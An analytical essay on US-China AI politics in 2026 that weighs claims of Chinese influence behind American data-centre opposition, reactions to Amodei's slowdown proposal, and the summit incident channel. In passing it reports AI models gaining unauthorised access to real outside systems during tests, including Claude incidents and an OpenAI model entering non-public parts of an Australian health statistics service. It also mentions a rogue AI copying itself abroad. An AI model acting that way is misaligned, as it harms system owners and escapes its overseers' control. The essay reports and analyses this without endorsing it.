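In a second part, published in June, the Bitcoin Policy Institute examined the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small American Marxist party. It counted 21 PSL campaigns against data centres in 14 states and concluded that they had helped to delay, scale back or block about $23.6 billion of investment. The results included ten local moratoria, one permanent ban and four projects that councils rejected or developers withdrew.

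The institute is not neutral. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes it as a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. The institute says it has spent two years arguing that American leadership in computing infrastructure, including for AI, is essential to national security. Sam Lyman, who wrote the institute's report, used to advise the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and write his speeches, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. None of this makes the findings false, and the institute concedes that most of the opposition is homegrown.

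The $23.6 billion can be attributed to Beijing only if Beijing directs Singham's network, the network directs or sustains the PSL, and the PSL changed the outcome. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley 2026) examines the claims in detail. Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, disagrees with the campaigners about data centres, so evidence of a foreign plot would have helped his case.

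Masley accepts that the Singham network is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. A 2023 New York Times investigation found its output close to Beijing's positions on major issues. Its founder, Singham, moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. The network's link to the PSL is weaker. The PSL's leaders overlap heavily with those of the nonprofits, but Masley notes that the institute does not show that Singham funds the PSL, which dates from 2004, well before he began funding the network. *Why California Is a Crucial Artery in Beijing's Campaign Against American AI*, a summary of the research from Garry's List, says that the public cannot see whether China or anyone else pays for the PSL's work. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it is not evidence that China funds the PSL.

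The five projects that make up the total show how much depends on the party's role in each.

| Project | Value | What happened | The PSL's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The developer withdrew after the village called the project "not feasible" | Supported a residents' group that led the opposition |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused data centre permits | Led the campaign and gathered more than 20,000 signatures |
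| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city refused to annex the site, and the project moved to county land | A critical mobiliser, according to the institute |
| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The council unanimously rejected rezoning | Brought residents to oppose it, according to the institute |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew just before a council vote | A critical mobiliser, according to the institute |

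DeForest accounts for half of the $23.6 billion, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL) was helping with other people's campaign there. Masley considers Prince George's County the one clear case in which the PSL was responsible. Counting only that case would reduce the total to $5 billion. The Tucson project is going ahead outside the city.

Even the full sum for the PSL campaigns is less than a tenth of Data Center Watch's combined estimates for projects blocked or delayed in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, though some projects may appear in both estimates. The monitoring group's figure was more than $150 billion for 2025 (The Next Web, 2026) and about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026, according to *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026).

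The institute's allegation about billionaires has little to do with China. The institute cites more than $2 billion in grants from foreign-linked foundations. Masley found that the money was mostly European grants made over a decade to climate and other progressive causes, much of it before the data-centre building boom. Some recipients later opposed data centres. He also checked the 231 organisations behind a December 2025 letter demanding a national moratorium, and found that two had loose ties to the Singham network.

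### True stories, reposted

Alethea (2026), a threat intelligence company, reported in July that Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran were running coordinated campaigns to amplify American opposition to data centres, though it said the opposition itself was real. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press, argues that readers have concluded too much from such findings. Most of the material was true, and much of the Chinese material reworked reports by Reuters, The New York Times and other Western outlets. A Chinese outlet that repeats a Reuters story about electricity bills evidently finds the story useful, but Americans could already read the original.

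Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". But it had warned that such activity could stall permits and make projects too politically toxic to finish, which many readers would take as a claim about effects.

The backlash has simpler explanations. A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area. Masley traces the public's worry about water to American newspaper reports from May 2025. Dina Sadek of Graphika, a social media analysis company, told WIRED that domestic actors were leading the online conversation (*China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, 2026).

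These replies are strongest on causation, but a campaign that persuades nobody still shows what its organisers wanted. Masley therefore also disputes that the Chinese state was behind the posts. He cites Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University and doubts that a government serious about covert work would use OpenAI's own product. His doubt is reasonable, but contractors can be careless, and OpenAI could not say why those behind the posts chose ChatGPT. Linvill also told NPR that he could not rule out secret payments to influencers.

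State media coverage is the clearest case of an official double standard. The Bitcoin Policy Institute points out that CGTN and China Daily blame data centres for rising American energy bills, while China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own data centres. Masley agrees that Beijing does not mean what it says about American data centres. But the outlets may be more interested in showing America failing than in stopping construction. Much of the Chinese material that Alethea found was triumphalist and apparently written for readers in China.

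The accusation is also useful to the people who make it. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre in Utah, called local opponents "proxies for the Chinese government" and later admitted that he had "no evidence" that China funded them. Beijing makes a similar accusation about American messaging. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) repeats a WIRED report that an industry-backed group, Build American AI, had offered influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The article appeared on 10 June, the day OpenAI published its findings.

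### The Sanders panel

Only one of the Bitcoin Policy Institute's allegations directly concerns Chinese AI safety experts. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion at the US Capitol on the existential threat from AI. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online from China. The institute called the event the "culmination of an influence campaign", and Lyman told WIRED that it was "such an obvious psyop".

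Both Chinese speakers held official posts, though neither was a minister or a diplomat. Xue is a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council as a Counsellor and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to a University of Hong Kong biography. He is also a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution in Washington. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile from a Singapore AI conference, lists Zeng as a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a member of the same committee and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A city government bureau supervises that institute, according to Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University.

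So it would be wrong to treat them as wholly independent. A State Council counsellor probably would not address an American senator's event if Beijing strongly objected. But tolerance is much weaker evidence than an instruction would be, and Sanders had ordinary reasons to invite two of China's best-known experts on the subject. He defended the invitation in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) by pointing out that Trump was about to meet Xi.

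In the full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, safe enough to avoid catastrophe. He summarised a statement that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported as "we should stop superintelligence". He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that was provably 100 per cent safe.

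Xue called international efforts fragmented and not effective enough. He described Chinese regulation as a balance between innovation and safety, with "weaknesses and problems here and there". He wanted the United States and China to find "safe zones" for cooperation, such as shared safety standards and protocols, and to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

Neither of them mentioned data centres. Sanders mentioned them twice, when he described the companies' spending and at the end, when he welcomed opposition to data centres as a sign that people wanted a say. So it was an American politician who connected fear of superintelligence with anger about local building at this event.

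The Bitcoin Policy Institute also says that Xue repeated his criticism of American chip controls on the Senate platform. The remark appears neither in the transcript nor in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), the text of his answers that his institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, published two weeks later. The Bitcoin Policy Institute also says that Xue's television interview on the subject took place less than three months before the panel, but the dates it gives are fourteen months apart.

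The panel came too late to have inspired Sanders's proposed moratorium. He called for one in December 2025 and introduced his bill on 25 March, five weeks before the panel. Masley adds that the bill would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without comparable AI safeguards. That would include China, so the bill would be a strange result for a Chinese influence campaign.

One of Xue's remarks does fit the claim that Beijing wants American AI slowed. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the two countries were in an AI race, and Americans who believed him would have less reason to hurry. His position is hard to reconcile with Johnson's account of the Party's priorities. Xue argued that companies from any country might produce the next breakthrough, and that the real competition was to build the best models safely. An adviser who wanted both governments to cooperate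 could make the same argument.

Zeng's call to stop superintelligence would restrain the leading country first, but it would also rule out a technology that Chinese companies may want to build. Zeng was also less alarming than the other scientists. Tegmark said a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction was an underestimate, and Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if nobody acted. Zeng told Krueger that he disagreed with his bleak view of the future and hoped for a "super altruistic" AI. If Beijing had wanted to frighten Americans out of building AI, Krueger's message would have suited that aim better than Zeng's.

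### From electricity bills to safety warnings

The covert posts are reasonable evidence that some people working for Chinese officials wanted to obstruct American AI, or at least to stir up controversy about it. They do not show that Chinese safety bodies or their warnings serve that purpose. OpenAI traced one campaign to a probable contractor for provincial governments and could not identify who employed the people running the other. It reported no link between either campaign and TC260, CnAISDA, Xue or Zeng.

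The examples OpenAI published also deal with different subjects, namely electricity prices, tariffs and leaked user data. None of them warns that AI might deceive its operators or escape human control. If Beijing had designed its safety warnings to alarm Americans, its covert accounts would have been a natural place to spread them. The absence of such warnings is only slight evidence against the slow-the-rival reading, since the people running the accounts may have thought that electricity bills would persuade more people.

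Even if Beijing ordered attacks on American data centres, that would not prove its safety concerns were insincere. A government that truly feared runaway AI would have good reason to slow the country most likely to build it, and might do so dishonestly. But it would also have reason to restrain its own laboratories, so China's conduct at home is better evidence of its sincerity than its contractors' posts on X.

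To connect the posts with the safety warnings, investigators would need evidence such as an instruction from a Chinese propaganda or security office to spread the warnings of named safety experts abroad. Such an instruction might appear in work reports like those OpenAI read. Chinese state funding for American groups that campaign specifically against superintelligence would also be significant, especially if Chinese officials had chosen the message. Opinions that match Beijing's, or interviews with Chinese state media, would not be enough, because that standard would implicate nearly every prominent Chinese academic.

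Investigators could also check whether the covert accounts switch from posting about electricity bills to posting about loss of control of AI whenever Congress debates limits on frontier models. That pattern would suggest that someone was using the warnings to try to slow American AI. It would not show that the scientists who wrote the warnings were insincere, since a propagandist can exploit an honest warning as easily as a true story about electricity prices.

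The strongest evidence against China's sincerity would be internal guidance telling Chinese officials and engineers to disregard the dangers their government describes to foreigners. In the published record, TC260's framework and the *Qiushi* article do the opposite and warn readers inside China about AI's dangers.

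## Beijing's answer to the slowdown proposal of September 2026

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic publicly called for an AI slowdown, and the heads of two rival companies agreed with him. Beijing condemned the proposal. That counts somewhat against the slow-the-rival reading, because a government that wanted American AI slowed would have had reason to welcome the call. But it is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the proposal came with restrictions on China that any Chinese government would have rejected, and the White House did not support the slowdown itself.

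### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Castillo and Chan reported his prediction that a swarm of AI agents could otherwise take over the internet within six to twelve months. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

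Amodei wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he accepted would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible. According to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping that lead. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

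In this plan, the chip controls make the slowdown possible. The further behind China stays, the more time American laboratories can spend on safety before anyone overtakes them. The reasoning is coherent, but China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage so that its rival can be careful. Some analysts quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) already regard export controls as a kind of slowdown that Washington has forced on China alone.

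### The official replies

Global Times responded first, on 13 September, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan points out that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Donald Trump had played down calls for a slowdown that same weekend, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The essay came closest to American policy in its section on chips.

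Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering" on 14 September. Global Times reports that he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, so he may have been objecting to fear of China rather than fear of AI. He did not say that AI was safe, and TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI on the same day. The researcher Gabriel Wagner said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

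Guo could still have said that China would discuss the pace of development on equal terms, which would have had no downside for him and might have embarrassed Washington. Instead he called for the open and inclusive development of AI. His silence about pace is slight evidence that Beijing did not want to discuss it with anyone. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty and has spent years narrowing the gap.

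### The Chinese case against American safety claims

Global Times set out the Chinese case most fully in its investigation of 18 September, which begins with Anthropic's conduct. While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon. It was also paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. The newspaper cites The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. It also faults OpenAI for releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, but Altman had not yet endorsed the slowdown at that point.

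The investigation also questions the essay's timing. The day before Amodei published it, reports emerged that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. That is possible, but a company also gives investors a reason not to buy its shares when it tells them that its products may soon help to take over the internet and ought to improve more slowly.

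Liu Dian of Fudan University made a better argument, that compulsory testing and outside audits would slow newcomers more than the leaders, who can more easily pay for them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made the same accusation against the slowdown proposal. The argument can hold even if nobody is lying, since a rule can protect both the public and the largest companies. It also applies to Chinese companies that help TC260 write its standards.

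The accusation of containment is the hardest to deny, because Amodei openly asked for much of it. Besides chip controls, he wanted stronger action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Days earlier, three American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, and China's commerce ministry had called the accusation groundless. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics concluded that the demands were presented as safety measures but really served American advantage.

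Some university scholars made a narrower case. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan, said that governance should not become a tool for locking in a technological lead. But he also complained that Washington's fixation on China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside, which makes sense only if the risks are real. Both work at state universities and were speaking to a state newspaper that chose what to print, so their remarks are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think in general. Xin's remarks are still useful evidence that a critic of Amodei's plan could take the fears behind it seriously.

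The Chinese case becomes much weaker when it is used to explain every American position. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026) cites experts who argue that the executives who want a slowdown and the American officials who oppose one are both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". He may be right about some of them. But if asking for a slowdown and refusing one are both signs of containment, no American position on pace could count as evidence against the containment claim.

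### The American replies

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). All the laboratories might be safer if they all slowed down, but any one that slows alone may lose its position and do little to reduce the danger. Anthropic's contracts for computing power show that it won't slow down alone, but Amodei had not promised that it would. The contracts don't show whether it would keep to a joint agreement.

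Amodei can also answer that he supports chip controls for safety reasons. He warned that if China took the lead in AI, the United States and every other country would be in "grave danger". Someone who fears both runaway AI and a powerful autocracy with AI would want to slow development and also stay ahead of China. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down as well. This defense is stronger against the charge of hypocrisy than against the charge of self-interest, because Anthropic would profit from both the slowdown and the chip controls.

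The companies had also disclosed information that made them look bad. On 9 September, three days before the essay, Anthropic said its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Global Times itself reported the disclosure. A company preparing to sell shares has little obvious reason to invent such failures, though it may have expected the news to come out anyway.

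American officials' responses do not fit the theory that the slowdown was a national plan to hold China back, since one would then expect Washington to support it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would give up America's edge over China, and The News International reported that Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". The American government mostly worried that a slowdown would help Beijing, while Chinese commentators mostly worried that it would help American companies.

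Zhou Mi, of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, told Qi that Americans always assume others "will do to them what they would do to others". His colleagues were reasoning similarly. Chinese reporters compare Anthropic's warnings with its contracts for computing power, and American sceptics compare TC260's warnings with the State Council's adoption targets. Both comparisons are fair, but they mostly measure how much priority each side gives safety. A reader who takes rapid development as proof that China's warnings are false, or excuses it because of the prisoner's dilemma, should judge Anthropic the same way.

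### What the refusal shows

The response to a proposal would depend on Beijing's motive and on what the proposal contains. The table shows the expected response to four versions of a slowdown.

| Proposal | Sincere concern | Diplomatic | Slow the rival | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratories slow down alone | Welcome it | Praise it and offer little | Welcome it strongly | Little interest |
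| Both countries slow down and Washington tightens chip controls | Refuse, perhaps with a counter-offer | Refuse in public | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both countries slow down and chip controls stay as they are | Negotiate over checks | Negotiate, and avoid strict checks | Refuse, or sign and cheat | Resist foreign inspectors |
| Both countries slow down and Washington lifts chip controls | Accept if checks are fair | Accept if checks are light | Accept, then use the chips to catch up | Accept if inspectors stay out |

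Amodei's proposal is closest to the second row, where every motive leads to a refusal. Suppose a sincere government would have refused it with probability 0.95, and one acting for diplomatic reasons or to slow its rivals with probability 0.99. If the three readings start out equally likely, the refusal lowers the probability of sincere concern from 0.33 to 0.32. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

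Some people would put the proposal in the first row, because Amodei thought democratic countries could begin to slow down before China agreed. A government that mainly wanted to slow its rival might then have kept quiet and let the Americans slow down. Beijing instead attacked the essay, which made it easier for American opponents of a slowdown to say that China would never cooperate, so the refusal remains slight evidence against the slow-the-rival reading. But Beijing may have cared more about the chip controls, or thought that a slowdown would never happen.

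Beijing also gave up nothing by refusing, because there was no offer to accept. Amodei runs a company and could not have signed an agreement with China, lifted a chip restriction or made Google slow down. Guo's answer is therefore weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, as a warm welcome would have been.

A US proposal that left chip controls as they were would have been more revealing. It would also have needed a term that no laboratory slows down until both governments have signed, so that neither side could gain by delay. Suppose a sincere Chinese government would open detailed negotiations on such terms with probability 0.5, a diplomatic one with probability 0.4, and a rival-slowing one with probability 0.1, because a mutual limit would freeze China in second place. If the three readings started out equally likely, their probabilities would become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if Beijing opened negotiations,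 and 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45 if it refused.

Negotiations would therefore count heavily against the slow-the-rival reading but would do little to distinguish sincerity from diplomacy, because a government seeking standing would also welcome talks with a superpower. Distinguishing those two would require seeing what checks China accepted. The calculation also shows that a refusal can count for or against the slow-the-rival reading. Beijing seems less likely to want its rival slowed if it turns down a one-sided American pause, and more likely if it turns down a mutual one.

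An offer to lift chip controls would be a worse test of sincerity. China has wanted that for years, so it would have good reason to accept regardless of its views on AI. Keeping the controls raises the opposite problem. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to Castillo and Chan, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power. Any serious proposal will have to address her question, because each side fears a chokepoint the other controls.

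### The Washington summit

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Officials had been preparing for AI talks before Amodei published, so the AI agreements that came out of the visit were not a reply to him. *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026) reports that on 7 September foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about reports of an AI dialogue within weeks, said the two sides were in communication. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officials then held a first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before the summit.

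Trump and Xi agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes these terms from each government's announcement. The two leaders did not agree to any slowdown. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

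The announcements are nearly identical except for the name. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said the two leaders had agreed on that term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the American name is not evidence that the leaders discussed systems far more capable than people.

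Trade officials seem to have had a large part in the dialogue. Its first session took place as part of the trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been its main American spokesman. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao told him to ask the Chinese department responsible, without naming it, Beijing Daily reported. Trade officials can make binding bargains and have their leaders' attention, but they may also treat AI safety as something to exchange for concessions on chips or tariffs.

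Guo said on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the dialogue, and linked this to a "constructive" and strategically stable relationship between equals (Xinhua). On the diplomatic reading, Beijing wants equality with Washington, but a sincere government would also want to be treated as an equal before it discussed its AI accidents.

### What happened in November

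Beijing said the next exchange would take place in November, while Washington said it would take place by November. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

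EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the governments still had not announced a separate date. China's public summary had not mentioned Bessent's plans for testing. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one.

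Whether the channel works will depend on these details. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case, since it happened in a third country and apparently did little harm. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

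Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

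The Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised November exchange, since Bessent had linked the two. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session. The governments had not published shared testing methods or criteria for alerts. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may just be another description of the military understanding.

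Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still went ahead with the meeting, so Beijing was willing to talk about AI risk while chip controls were getting tighter. This suggests that the controls alone do not explain its hostility to a slowdown. But a government gives up much less by talking than by slowing down, so it could reasonably accept talks while refusing a slowdown.

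### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The two governments had a similar experience under Joe Biden, who agreed with Xi in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials who work on technology led the American side, while the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

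On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France had made that commitment in 2022, and an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024. China's agreement therefore took some months of persuasion, which suggests that Beijing saw some disadvantage in agreeing.

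| Exchange | What China agreed to | Cost to China | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A meeting | Almost none | That officials met |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Low, unless it had planned to automate launches | Almost nothing |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Low now, higher when China has an accident to report | Whether messages arrive, but not what either side leaves out |
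| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations, according to Bessent | Possibly high as weapons become more autonomous | Almost nothing |

The nuclear statement is credible mainly because both countries would lose if a faulty program started a nuclear war. That also makes it weak evidence about motive, since a government would want to avoid such a war whether or not it feared AI in general. The promise would be hard to verify because it depends on software inside some of the most secret systems either country has. An officer who approves whatever a computer recommends would also technically keep it.

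The Shenzhen understanding covers far more and is even vaguer. Armies already use AI to find targets and guide drones, so a strict rule on human involvement could slow them down in combat. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. "Major" could exclude most drone attacks, and "involved" could mean only that a general orders an operation that machines then carry out.

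The incident channel is the most promising of these agreements as a test of sincerity, because using it could harm the country that reports. Zhang and Du note that whoever discloses a failure helps everyone but bears the consequences alone, and may reveal a weakness to attackers. If a Chinese model broke into a foreign network and Beijing reported it before anyone else had noticed, that would be much better evidence of concern than setting up the channel, which the diplomatic reading explains just as well. Silence would be harder to interpret, since outsiders may not know whether there was anything to report.

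### Two ideas of what AI is for

Matt Sheehan explains the refusal without assuming bad faith or a plot. In his interview with Thompson, he says that Xi sees AI as a technology for improving many industries, as the name of the "AI+" plan suggests. People in the United States, by contrast, fit almost every development into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a model misbehaves or solves a hard mathematical problem, they ask whether AGI is close. Chinese political leaders see the same events without already assuming that they are steps toward AGI.

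If Sheehan is right, the two leaderships would judge a slowdown very differently. A leader who expects AI to surpass people within a few years may think safety is well worth some lost growth. One who sees AI mainly as a way to improve factories and hospitals would be giving up those improvements to prevent a danger that may seem distant. Such a leader could sincerely support testing, incident reports and human control while rejecting a pause.

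Other Chinese ideas about AI may also make a slowdown seem less urgent. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to develop gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world rather than through software that rapidly improves itself. An official who shares that expectation has less reason to fear the next few months. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. That confidence could be misplaced, particularly if the system had already copied itself abroad, but it can still be sincere.

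Sheehan's account fits political leaders better than companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on AI that could govern its own improvement. Sheehan's account is harder to reconcile with Johnson's claim that AGI is a top priority for the Party's technology planners, and with the warning about an "intelligence explosion" that *Qiushi* published in November. Chinese leaders may be moving closer to the American view, but one strongly worded article and a few planners' ambitions are not enough to show that.

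The account also weakens the strongest form of the sincere-concern reading. If China's leaders have not concluded that AGI is near, they probably have a moderate fear rather than a great one, and refuse a slowdown because they rank that fear below growth and independence from American technology. Bessent takes the opposite view of the stakes. According to Sheehan, he believes that if China reached superintelligence first, it could disable American cyber and nuclear defences and keep the United States permanently subordinate.

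Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real but doubts that superintelligence would give either of them a "decisive strategic advantage". He says specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. His doubt matters to Amodei's plan because the case for keeping China behind is strongest if even a short lead can be decisive. If it can't, the United States could risk a smaller lead in exchange for a mutual slowdown, and China could accept second place for a while without fearing it would be permanent.
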